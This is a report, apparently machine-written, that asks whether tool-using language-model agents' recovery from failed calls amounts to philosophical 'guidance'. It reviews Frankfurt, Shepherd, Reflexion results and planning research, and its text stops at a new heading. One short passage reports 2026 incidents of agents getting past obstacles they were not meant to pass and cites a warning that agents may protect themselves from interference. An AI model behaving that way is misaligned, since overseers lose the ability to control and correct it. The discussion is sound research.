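# Error recovery and self-correction in tool-using language-model agents: is it guidance?

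## Guidance, control and the tool-using agent

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, works on a task by calling other programs, for example to search the web, edit files, run code or change a booking. These calls often fail, and an agent will commonly read that a call has failed and try something else. Engineers call this error recovery or self-correction. Philosophers of action have an older term, guidance, for the control an agent has over its behaviour while the behaviour is under way, which includes being ready to correct it if it goes off course. Error recovery and guidance may be the same thing, but deciding whether they are takes a fairly exact idea of what guidance requires and evidence about what these agents do when their calls fail.

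### One failed call

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the closing date in a file of competition rules. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text called the context, which contains general instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request. The model has only this context and what training has left in its parameters to go on. It reads the context and writes a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a particular program. The call specifies the file-editing tool, the old date and the new date, but leaves the file's location empty.

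The harness passes the call to the tool. The tool requires a location, so it changes nothing and returns a tool result, a line of text stating that a required field is empty. The harness adds the faulty call and its result to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The model writes a second call, identical to the first except that it includes the location. The tool makes the edit and returns a confirmation, which the harness also adds to the context, and the model writes a closing message to the user.

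The same model produced both calls by the same process. The harness added a few lines to the context and ran the model again, without switching to a special repair routine. Those lines plausibly led to the correction, but one example cannot establish this, because models usually generate text with some randomness and the second call might have been right anyway. In other systems, the harness handles some failures itself, for instance by resending a request without running the model. For this reason, "agent" here means the model together with its harness, and "the model" means the model alone.

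The model can change direction while it is writing a call, since each word depends on the words before it. But once the harness has sent the call, the model in this example does nothing until the result comes back. So if the agent guides anything beyond the wording of its requests, it does so from one call to the next.

### Frankfurt on guidance

Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978, reprinted 1988) tries to explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. Most philosophers at the time looked for this difference in the causes of the movement, and most still do. In Donald Davidson's version of this causal theory, a person flips a switch intentionally only if the movement is caused by the right pair of mental states, such as a favourable attitude towards lighting the room and a belief that flipping the switch will do it.

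The right mental states can cause the right movement in the wrong way. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) retells Alfred Mele's example of a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. He wanted the glass to fall and his intention caused it to fall, yet he did not knock it over intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and they have not agreed on how to solve the problem.

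In response, Frankfurt accepted that actions have causes, but denied that any particular kind of causal history belongs to the nature of an action. He held that whether movements count as an action depends on whether the person guides them as they occur. Di Nucci (2013) wants to revive this idea as a rival to causal theories, and quotes Frankfurt's more exact version in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. Frankfurt wrote that behaviour is purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for forces which would otherwise interfere with it, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments.

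The second condition excludes cases in which the same causes explain both the error and its correction. A pendulum that swings past its lowest point comes back, but gravity and momentum explain both the overshoot and the return. The failed call seems different, because whatever led the model to leave the field empty does not explain why the field was full the second time. Explaining that requires a further mechanism that responds to errors. On Frankfurt's view, when a person acts, the activity of such a mechanism is the person's guidance of the behaviour, rather than a further thing that the person guides.

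Guidance can therefore be present when no correction takes place. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with the speed and direction and never touches the controls. He still guides the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci describes guidance as a passive form of control. He wants a passive form because defining action as whatever an agent controls would be circular if control were always something the agent did.

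Someone watching the car roll down the hill cannot tell whether the driver is ready to brake or has fallen asleep. The difference lies only in what would happen if, say, a child ran into the road. Similarly, an agent that completes a task without error has shown very little about its guidance, however useful it may have been. We learn much more when something goes wrong, so tool failures are a good place to look for evidence of guidance.

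Mele has disputed Frankfurt's reading of the case, and Di Nucci replies to him in part of his paper. They disagree about whether this kind of control must have psychological states, such as intentions, among its causes. Di Nucci argues that it need not. If he is right, we can ask whether a language-model agent guides its behaviour before we establish that it has beliefs and desires. However, Di Nucci does not doubt that human agents have such states, and he offers guidance as a direction to pursue rather than a finished theory.

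Frankfurt attributed guidance to simple animals as well as people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that purposeful animal behaviour is a low-level kind of active doing, as when a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, reads Frankfurt as holding that guidance comes in degrees, from a spider spinning its web to a person casting a vote, with a level of agency to match each level of guidance. So a system can guide what it does without deliberating or reflecting on its reasons.

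The guidance must be the agent's own. When the light fades, a person's pupils dilate. This movement compensates for a change in conditions and is purposive in Frankfurt's sense, but we would not call it something the person does. In the passage that Aguilar quotes, Frankfurt therefore gives the theory of action two tasks. It has to explain what guided behaviour is and specify when the guidance belongs to the agent and not merely to "some local process going on within the agent's body".

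Aguilar argues that guidance also requires the guiding and guided events to overlap in time. Frankfurt held that nothing can guide an event through its course from a temporal distance, and he objected to theories based only on antecedents partly for this reason. Aguilar allows an exception for ballistic actions, which happen too fast for the agent to affect them once they have begun. A tool call is similar in that the agent cannot affect it once the harness has sent it, but this is because of the loop's design rather than the call's speed. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the agent guided the whole process of editing the file than whether it guided the first, faulty call to its end. The error message arrived midway through that process and led to the second call.

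### Shepherd on control

Frankfurt's driver must be able to intervene "more or less effectively", but Frankfurt does not say how to measure effectiveness. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd provides a measure in a 2013 paper. He observes that writers on action mention many qualified forms of control but that no general account of control itself exists, and he builds one from the match between behaviour and a plan.

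On this view, the content of an intention is a plan. A basketball player who intends to make a shot may have a plan to square up to the basket, locate the rim, aim just beyond its front edge, follow through, and make the shot. She succeeds fully when her behaviour matches the whole plan, and to a lesser degree when it comes close. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) extends this from intentions to a wider class he calls plan-states. Following Myles Brand, he represents a plan as a set of types of behaviour, an ordering of them by which depends on which, and a specification of which results are the goals. Plans may also include back-up strategies and second-best outcomes. An agent can match one part of a plan without matching another. For example, it may perform every step perfectly but in the wrong order, and if it achieves the goal anyway, it was lucky.

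The definition has to deal with luck. Shepherd's example is Frankie, a hopeless batter who in practice hits the tee more often than the ball. One day he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard, and hits one. His intention helped cause behaviour that matched its content perfectly, but he exercised little or no control. We would want to know whether he could do it again, and whether he could still do it if the pitch came in a little faster or an inch higher. Shepherd calls the missing quality flexible repeatability.

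The definition makes this a number. An agent possesses control to degree *d*, with respect to an intention and a chosen level of closeness to the plan, if and only if *d* is its rate of success at reaching that level. The rate is taken over a sufficiently large and well-selected set of circumstances in which the agent has the intention and attempts to carry it out:

*d* = (circumstances in which behaviour reaches the chosen level) ÷ (all circumstances in the set)

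Suppose that Bill intends to hit the bullseye in each of 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is then 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw must land to count as a success. Shepherd doubts that there is any precise fact about Bill's total control beyond such figures. He thinks that when people say one player has "more control" than another, they are loosely referring to these figures.

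Shepherd's account allows an agent to do something intentionally the first time it tries, before it has any record of success. The circumstances in the set are counterfactual, so control depends on how the agent would fare across them, and an agent can have this capacity before it has ever used it. A single success may therefore be a real exercise of control, but an observer would need repeated trials to tell.

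The measure of control depends on which circumstances are included in the set, and a careless choice can produce almost any result. If the set has only two members, one in which Frankie hits the home run and one in which he misses, his control is one half. The 2021 book counts a set as large enough when adding members no longer makes a substantive difference to the measure. Whoever measures control should also specify which features stay fixed, which vary, and perhaps by how much. Shepherd distinguishes narrow control, measured by holding the surroundings constant and varying only the agent's own condition, from wide control, measured by varying the surroundings too. For example, a decent amateur may throw well in his own pub with his own darts and badly anywhere else, while a professional throws well in most places and with most darts.

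The distinction applies fairly directly to language-model agents. Running the same agent many times on the same file, with the same tools, approximately measures its narrow control, since only the randomness within the agent differs between runs. Changing the file, the tools or the wording of the error message gives a wider measure. In an invented example, an agent receives 100 versions of the date-changing task, and its first call fails in each. It recovers in 90 of them if the error message names the empty field, but in 40 if the message is a numerical code. Each figure measures the agent's degree of control over a different set of circumstances, so a reported success rate is incomplete without a description of that set.

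What counts as part of the agent also matters. Shepherd requires that the agent's causal powers be fixed in some principled way, because tools enhance them, and he thinks it plausible to count relevant tools in the environment as part of the agent's physical constitution. By analogy, one may treat the harness as part of the agent, and the success rate then describes the model and harness together. Assessing the model alone would require holding the harness fixed and varying the model, or removing the harness's help.

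It is harder to say whether a language-model agent has plans in Shepherd's sense. His plan-states must represent something as to be done, they must help move the agent towards it at least partly because their content sets out a way of getting there, and they must be states of the agent rather than of a sub-system. Many models write out a plan before they act, and this text is an obvious candidate, but it would fail the second condition if it had no influence on the behaviour. When measuring control, we can partly avoid this difficulty because Shepherd also defines control with respect to a goal, which requires only that the agent try to achieve the goal. He introduces this version to compare players whose plans differ in detail. A test that sets an agent a task and counts its successes measures something close to control in this sense, assuming the agent is trying.

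### Whose guidance is it?

A high success rate does not by itself make a system an agent. Shepherd points out that engineers and biologists speak of control in any system whose behaviour they can model in terms of goal-states and processes that drive the system towards them, and that such a system may not be an agent. Frankfurt raised the same difficulty with his example of the pupil of the eye, and Denis Buehler has pursued it furthest.

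Buehler (2021), in *Agential capacities*, divides the problem of guidance in two, much as Frankfurt did. A theory must explain how activities come to be flexibly coordinated towards a goal, and why that coordination is the individual's. Causal theorists have a promising answer to the first part. They say that an intention sends instructions to the systems that produce movement, while a feedback mechanism compares the results with the intention and starts a correction when the two differ. But thermostats and the endocrine system also contain feedback mechanisms, and it is doubtful that a mechanism of that sort would amount to a person's guidance, even if it happened to help carry out the person's intention. Buehler finds that no existing causal theory explains what property a feedback mechanism must have for its activity to count as the individual's own. John Bishop's theory, for example,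 requires a connection to the individual's "central" states, but does not say what makes a state central.

The rival school, the primitivists, starts from a basic capacity of the whole individual to act. On this view, guidance belongs to the individual, but only because the primitivists stipulate that it does. Buehler complains that they say too little about what this capacity is or how it relates to the processes psychologists study.

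Buehler's own proposal is empirical. He argues that in human beings a psychological sub-system, the executive system, constitutes a capacity to guide visual attention. *Guidance of Visual Attention*, an earlier statement of the approach, describes three of the system's functions: switching between tasks, keeping relevant memories active, and inhibiting distractions and habitual responses. A monkey that searches a bush for berries guides its attention from place to place. When a spider suddenly appears and captures the monkey's attention, the executive system has no part in that shift. The system is a plausible basis for the individual's guidance because it coordinates many of the individual's capacities in pursuit of the individual's goals. Buehler compares it to a mountain guide, who chooses the peak, knows how to use the rope and the map, and keeps the party moving towards the summit when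 the climb becomes difficult.

Buehler conjectures that some central structure, which need not be psychological, unifies the capacities of any agent when it guides an act. He does not claim that every agent must have an executive system like ours, so looking for human executive functions in a language-model agent would not settle whether it guides its acts. But on his account, anyone who claims that an agent guided its recovery from the empty field must show more than a feedback loop. They must explain why the correction belongs to the agent as a whole rather than to a local process within it, comparable to pupil dilation.

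Neither account, as stated, requires the agent to feel anything. Frankfurt defines guidance by compensating adjustments and the readiness to make them, and Shepherd defines control by plans and rates of success. One remark of Frankfurt's might suggest otherwise. He wrote that a person performing an action is necessarily "in touch with" the movements of his body, and Aguilar connects this with the direct knowledge people ordinarily have of what they are doing. But Aguilar takes the phrase itself to mean that no gap in space or time separates the agent from the action, and the remark is not part of the definition of purposive behaviour. Shepherd discusses conscious awareness in his book's chapter on knowledgeable action, which he treats as a kind of excellence in agents.

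### Four questions for the evidence

The four questions below are this report's own, derived from Frankfurt's and Shepherd's accounts. Neither account is about language models or provides a test for them, and a different reading of the accounts might produce a different list.

Something has to trigger an adjustment, and Frankfurt calls this negative feedback. In the example, the tool supplied that feedback in plain words. An agent that notices a mistake only when a message announces it would have a narrower readiness to adjust than one that can also notice, without help, a wrong answer or a result that does not make sense.

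The adjustments Frankfurt had in mind compensate for the interference, so it is not enough for the agent to do something different after a failure. Its behaviour must return to a course that can still achieve the task. If the model had filled the empty field with the location of some other file, the error message would have disappeared, but the tool might well have changed the wrong document. The right response presumably also depends on the kind of error, since supplying a missing value fixes an empty field but does not help when a tool is temporarily out of service.

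Guidance also has to continue for as long as the behaviour does. A driver who falls asleep after the first mile is no longer guiding the car, even if it keeps moving. So the third question is whether the agent's control lasts through a long task, where the context fills up with earlier results and mistakes, and a small early error may cause damage much later.

The last question, taken directly from Shepherd, is whether the agent can repeat its success, both on the same task and when the circumstances change. Buehler's demand applies to each of the four questions rather than adding a fifth. Whenever an agent detects an error, responds well, keeps going or succeeds again, one can ask whether this was due to the agent as a whole, some part of the harness, or chance.

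Control comes in degrees, so an agent that sometimes fails may still be guiding its behaviour. Bill is aiming his darts even though he misses the bullseye 89 times in 100, and Shepherd holds that a player exercises some control even when a free throw hits the rim and bounces out. Occasional recovery doesn't establish guidance either, because an agent that only varied its calls at random after each failure would sometimes hit on one that worked. Someone who saw only that run would be as poorly placed to judge the agent's control as a spectator who has watched Frankie bat once is to judge Frankie's.

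## The case that error recovery is guidance

Well before Frankfurt wrote, scientists explained purpose in terms of error correction, and they meant the explanation to cover machines as well as animals. If they were right, an agent that reads an error message and changes its next call already has much of what guidance requires. Philosophers have since asked what else an agent needs, and a few experiments bear on whether language-model agents have it.

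### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, through its inputs and outputs, ignoring how it works internally. An object's outputs are the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its inputs are the outside events that change it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

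In their scheme, behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A clock runs in an orderly way but works towards no final condition, so its behaviour is not purposeful, even though its maker had a purpose. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in its own right. It works by negative feedback, in which the remaining gap between torpedo and target controls its course, and signals from the target restrain any movement that would carry it too far.

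Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that all purposeful behaviour may be said to need negative feedback, because a signal from the goal must direct it at some point. They allowed that the signals can stop early. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after the strike begins can alter the movement. A single tool call resembles the snake's strike, while a series of calls is more like a homing torpedo's course, with longer gaps between corrections.

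Feedback does not guarantee good control. A machine that over-corrects receives a stronger signal in the opposite direction, swings back further, and eventually misses its goal. The 1943 essay compares this to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as he brings a glass of water to his mouth, until the water spills. A coding agent that fixed one part of a program by breaking another, then fixed the second by breaking the first, would have a similar fault.

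This approach suits the affirmative case because it requires no view about what happens inside a language model. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and organisms. By their standard, the agent that filled in the missing file location behaved purposefully, because it received a signal that it had not reached its goal and its next call corrected the error. But a torpedo also meets this standard, and few people would say that a torpedo acts, so meeting it is not enough to show that the recovery was the agent's own doing.

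### Expectations and problem-solving

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, try to supply some of what is missing. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan, and they updated their working paper in July 2026. They decline to look for a single definition of an agent and describe seven capacities, each of which a system may have to a greater or lesser degree:

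1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and using internal resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
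6. Learning: detecting whether an outcome agrees with expectations, and revising the expectations if it does not.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

A system can solve its own problems, or its problems can get solved by chance or by someone else's manipulation. Chai and Railton think part of the difference is a capacity for "on-going adjustment in response to feedback from doing", where the feedback consists of discrepancies between what the system expected and what its behaviour brought about. If they are right, error recovery is some of the evidence that a tool-using agent has a problem-solving capacity at all. They call this capacity for adjustment only part of the difference, so their claim does not imply that it is sufficient.

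A discrepancy between a result and an expectation is different from the gap between a torpedo and its target. Suppose an agent searches for a customer's record and gets two records with the same name. The call has succeeded, and the agent may be closer to its goal than before, but if it expected one record, something needs checking. An agent that compared results only with the final goal might not discover the problem until it had changed the wrong customer's booking. Expectations therefore allow earlier correction, but they also require more evidence, because someone has to show that the agent had one. The model could provide that evidence by writing before the call that the search should return one record. As with a written plan, this counts only if it influences what the agent does next.

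Unlike most philosophers of action, Chai and Railton discuss tool-using language models directly. They count web agents and coding agents such as Claude Code among the most commercially mature AI agents, and say that most modern agents already have components for reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation. In their simplest example, an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket checks film times and reviews without being told to, because the task requires the information.

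They are cautious about how far this goes. People still set most of the end goals, so an agent's freedom lies mainly in choosing sub-goals and carrying out plans. They describe models' counterfactual reasoning as relatively shallow so far, and leave open whether larger models alone will plan reliably over long tasks. They also see little reason to deny a robotic vacuum cleaner some claim to being an agent, as long as its limitations are kept in view. Since such a simple device can have some agency in this sense, a defender of the affirmative view needs to show that a language-model agent has a good deal of it.

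### Stricter conditions for artificial agency

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while systems trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples of the right output for each input, while in reinforcement learning it learns from rewards for its performance over a whole episode. Both teach the system to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, but reinforcement learning is also sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning how it changes later inputs. The resulting systems exploit these effects to do well over the episode.

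In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds a more demanding level. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

These arguments concern reinforcement learning in general, not language models that call tools, but they suggest what a defender should look for. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is closer to the supervised side of Butlin's contrast, but they now commonly add reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. A model with this further training might have learned to list a folder's contents before editing a file because the list makes the next call more likely to succeed, which would be sensitivity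 to instrumental value. The same training would naturally produce error recovery, since the agent earns a reward when it recovers but not when it gives up.

Butlin is more doubtful about language models in *The agency in language agents*. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he observes that it is not obvious that language agents are agents at all, since they select their outputs by querying language models. He is responding to Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that some of these systems have beliefs and desires. Their *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes systems that call a language model repeatedly for different cognitive tasks and pursue goals stored as readable text. If the model and harness count as one agent, a defender of the view that these systems are agents can reply that the query is a step in the agent's own decision. But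 this does not show that the parts work together in the way an agent's parts must.

Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* places systems along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Goal-directedness is the most basic, and he thinks a system without it is not an agent. In its minimal form, it requires a system to aim for certain states in many different situations and to try to maintain them when something disturbs them. Dung follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps to predict, explain or control its behaviour. A pocket calculator fails this test because we gain nothing by saying that it wants correct answers. An agent that keeps trying to change the closing date, using different means as different things go wrong, seems to pass it easily.

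A highly goal-directed system must also represent how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and choose on that basis. A system acting from habit has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by making a reward less valuable and seeing whether the animal still works for it. A similar test for a language-model agent would be to tell it, while it is recovering from a failed edit, that the user no longer needs the file. If the agent kept retrying the edit, its recovery would look more like a habit triggered by error messages than the pursuit of a goal.

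The picture is mixed on the other dimensions. Dung denies that language models have efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation, but he limits this claim to unaugmented models. An agent with a file-editing tool is augmented. By his standard it would presumably still have low efficacy, as a video-game character does, because it acts in a virtual environment. He also denies ChatGPT minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it. A tool-using agent usually needs a prompt too, though it may then make many tool calls without another. Following Butlin, Dung holds that planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.

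Intentionality, the ability to act for reasons, is the most demanding dimension. Dung proposes that a system qualifies if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to qualify. None of his five dimensions presupposes conscious experience, so his account suits a question about control. His account also makes one family of language-model agents particularly interesting, because engineers designed them to write down what they did wrong and why.

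### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the founding agent of this kind, which has four parts. An actor, which is a language model, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record of it and the score, then writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. The harness stores the reflection in a memory that holds one to three reflections, and adds it to the actor's context for the next attempt. The model's parameters don't change, so anything the agent learns is in the form of text.

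In one of their examples, an agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household environments. On its first attempt, the agent writes that it needs to find a mug and then a lamp, and searches the drawers. It reaches the first desk, where the environment lists both a mug and a lamp, and takes the mug. It then starts to look for a lamp, even though one was just listed. It goes to the second desk, which has no lamp, writes that it has found a lamp, and tries to use it. The environment returns a message that nothing happens. The agent repeats the action, gets the same message, and fails.

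The agent writes in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on the first desk, and that it will go there next time. After the harness resets the room, the agent goes straight to the first desk, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and completes the task.

The reflection contains the information that solved the problem, but its diagnosis is doubtful. It attributes the first failure to searching in the wrong order, yet the agent had both objects in front of it at the first desk. It overlooked the lamp and later imagined one somewhere else. On the second attempt, it picked up the mug before using the lamp, contrary to its own advice about the order. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that written reflection can redirect behaviour than that the agent understood its mistake. Frankfurt would look for guidance during the first attempt, when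 the agent had clear evidence of failure and repeated itself. The correction came between attempts, and the room was reset so that no trace of the failure remained.

Shinn and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of task, with different signals to tell the agent whether it had succeeded.

| Task | Feedback signal | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | A fixed rule that detects loops and overlong attempts | About 22 points lower | 130 solved (97%) |
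| HotPotQA, 100 questions, with Wikipedia search | Match with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, with the relevant text supplied | Match with the correct answer | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python programs | Tests the model wrote itself | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | Tests the model wrote itself | 60% | 68% |
| MBPP, Python programs | Tests the model wrote itself | 80.1% | 77.1% |
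| MBPP, Rust programs | Tests the model wrote itself | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode Hard, 40 Python problems | Tests the model wrote itself | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The question-answering and programming figures are for GPT-4, while the household tasks used the older GPT-3. The programming baseline made only one attempt at each problem, so the reflecting agent had the advantage of extra attempts as well as reflections. The household comparison is fairer because the baseline agent also restarted whenever the rule indicated that an attempt was going badly. That baseline stopped improving after six or seven attempts, while the reflecting agent was still solving new tasks at the twelfth. On HotPotQA, none of the baseline agents ever answered a question on a later attempt that it had missed on the first, even though the researchers had set the model to vary its answers. This is useful evidence against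 the idea that recovery is only lucky random variation.

The HotPotQA signal helped the agent a good deal, however. An evaluator with the correct answers marked the agent's wrong answers, and the agent retried only those, so retrying could not lower its score. People who use agents for real work seldom have the answers in advance.

Another experiment on the 50 Rust problems gives better evidence of what the reflection itself contributes. GPT-4 solved 60% with neither tests nor reflections. It also solved 60% when it had tests but did not explain a failure in words before writing a new program. With reflections but no tests it solved 52%, apparently because it could not tell when a program was already right and made harmful changes. With both, it solved 68%. The written explanation of the failed test therefore seems to be part of the separate corrective mechanism that Frankfurt's account requires.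 The gain is only four problems out of 50, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies much on the result.

Reflection did not help everywhere. On WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a suitable product, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at each of 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving. Its reflections were not useful, and its searches did not vary enough. They concluded that the method fails on tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration. On the Python problems in MBPP, reflection made the agent slightly worse than the baseline because the agent often stopped with a faulty program that had passed the model's own tests. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. A weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without reflection, which suggests that the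 benefit depends on the model as well as the loop.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) adapts the design to smart-home tasks, adding an evaluator that scores the agent after each action. If the score is zero, the model writes a new plan, which goes into a memory of up to three entries. The agent therefore corrects itself during the task, when the room has not been reset and earlier mistakes may still have effects. This fits Frankfurt's idea of guidance better than the original design did, but it does not show that the agent recovers more often. The 2023 figures also cannot show how much a separate reflection step adds to current models, since reasoning models already write out their reasoning before they act.

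### Repeating a failed action

In the mug episode, the agent's most obvious failing was to repeat an action that had just done nothing. Newer models seem to do this less. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined this as part of a larger study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers read the transcripts of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 failed runs by o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, and sorted them by type of failure.

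| Type of failure | GPT-4 (31 failed runs) | o1 (32 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repetition accounted for 39% of the GPT-4 failures and 6% of the o1 failures. Even with such small samples, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Kwa and colleagues see it as a sign that models have become much better at adapting to mistakes, which they name as one of the main reasons newer models can complete longer tasks.

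The comparison is indirect because it covers only failed runs, which leaves out every case in which either model recovered and succeeded. Since o1 succeeded at more tasks, its failures also came from harder ones. The number of runs abandoned too early also doubled. An agent that gives up stops repeating itself, so some of the fall in repetition may come from quitting earlier rather than adapting better. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. Both models are now old, and the comparison is best read as evidence of the direction of an early change.

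Several incidents in 2026 suggest that agents have gone further in this direction. The agents pursued goals past obstacles they were not meant to pass, which is evidence of flexibility but does not show whose plan their behaviour served. Chai and Railton warn that an agent able to form sub-goals that nobody specified may use that ability in unwelcome ways, such as protecting itself from interference.

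### The argument and its weakest premise

Put together, the case for the affirmative view runs as follows:

1. An agent guides its behaviour if the behaviour adjusts to interference so as to stay on a course that can achieve the goal, if it does this repeatedly and in varied circumstances, and if the adjustments are the agent's own.
2. After a failed tool call, language-model agents often adjust their behaviour and return to a course that can achieve the task.
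3. Information about the failure explains these adjustments, and chance does not.
4. The agents make such adjustments repeatedly, across many tasks and kinds of failure, including failures for which nobody wrote a specific response.
5. The adjustments belong to the agent as a whole, and not merely to a local process within it or to the people who built it.
6. Therefore, when language-model agents recover in this way, they guide their behaviour.

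The first premise combines Frankfurt's account with Shepherd's. Those who think, as Mele does, that guidance must have intentions among its causes would want to add a condition. The second and third premises have fairly good support, at least where the agent receives a signal that it has failed. The fourth is a matter of degree. WebShop shows that an agent can adjust well in one setting and hardly at all in another, but a defender can accept this and claim only as much guidance as the success rates warrant.

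The fifth premise is the most open to doubt. In the ALFWorld experiments, engineers wrote the rule that decided when an attempt was going badly, had the model write a reflection, limited how many reflections the agent could keep, and reset the room. A defender can point out that the rule contained nothing about lamps or desks. It could detect that the agent was stuck, but the model supplied the part of the correction that fitted the situation by working out from the record where the lamp was. People also rely on alarms and checklists that others designed, and we don't usually conclude that someone else is guiding them.

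This reply makes it plausible that the content of the correction came from within the agent. But an internal origin isn't enough for guidance, since the dilation of a person's pupils also comes from within the person. The gains from reflection and the fall in repeated actions don't meet Buehler's demand, because an agent could show both even if a local mechanism made its corrections.

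## The case that the agent does not guide its own recovery

Critics can give two reasons for not attributing the corrections to the agent as a whole. They can accept that these systems recover from errors but credit the recovery to the tests, tools and retry rules around the model (the outside-checks objection). Or they can argue that a language-model agent is not the sort of thing that can guide its behaviour, however well it recovers (the no-agent objection).

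### The model proposes and a verifier decides

The outside-checks objection draws mainly on research into planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. The researchers tested models on problems for which a program can check every plan. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus did better on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, and solved 356 of 600 problems without seeing a worked example. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved none of 600. The disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program, so Kambhampati and colleagues think the models were more likely retrieving familiar plans than planning. In Shepherd's terms, the model's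 control failed when only the vocabulary changed.

GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at producing them. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. When GPT-4 criticised its own colourings, its results got worse because it failed to recognise correct ones and replaced them. The Reflexion agent did much the same when it had no tests.

Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, divides the work accordingly. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan. Critics then examine different aspects of the plan and return any faults they find to the model, which writes another candidate. Where possible, the critics include sound verifiers, programs that accept a plan only if it is correct. Any guarantee that the final plan works therefore comes from the verifiers. The model affects only whether the candidates include a correct plan. It may also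 translate plans into a format the critics can read, or help experts write the problem descriptions that the verifiers rely on, but none of this requires the ability to plan.

A failed tool call can be seen in the same way, with the file-editing tool as the verifier that rejected the empty location. Kambhampati and colleagues say that in several studies claiming self-correction, a simulator or the operating system did the checking. They also argue that work such as Reflexion used forgiving environments, in which an agent can recover from a wrong step.

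Someone who thinks the agent does guide its own recovery can reply that people also depend on outside signals, such as alarms and checklists. A verifier can reject a plan, but something else has to produce a better one.

This reply leaves open whether the model makes any use of the criticism. Suppose that each candidate has a probability *p* of being correct and that the model ignores everything the critics tell it. The chance that at least one of *k* candidates is correct is:

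1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 12% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 72%. The true figure would be lower, since some problems are much harder than others and repeated attempts at a hard one tend to fail together. Still, a good verifier can greatly raise the success rate of a model that learns nothing from its failures. The model can be credited with contributing to the correction only if its attempts after criticism succeed more often than fresh attempts would. Reflexion passed this kind of comparison on HotPotQA, where simply trying again never helped.

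The planning results are also old. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a system which spends the same time on every word cannot be reasoning in a principled way. This argument is weaker for reasoning models, which can write at length before they answer a hard question. They also saw no reason to expect useful self-criticism from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may well supply something like this, so their findings may not hold for current models.

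### A retry that needs no model

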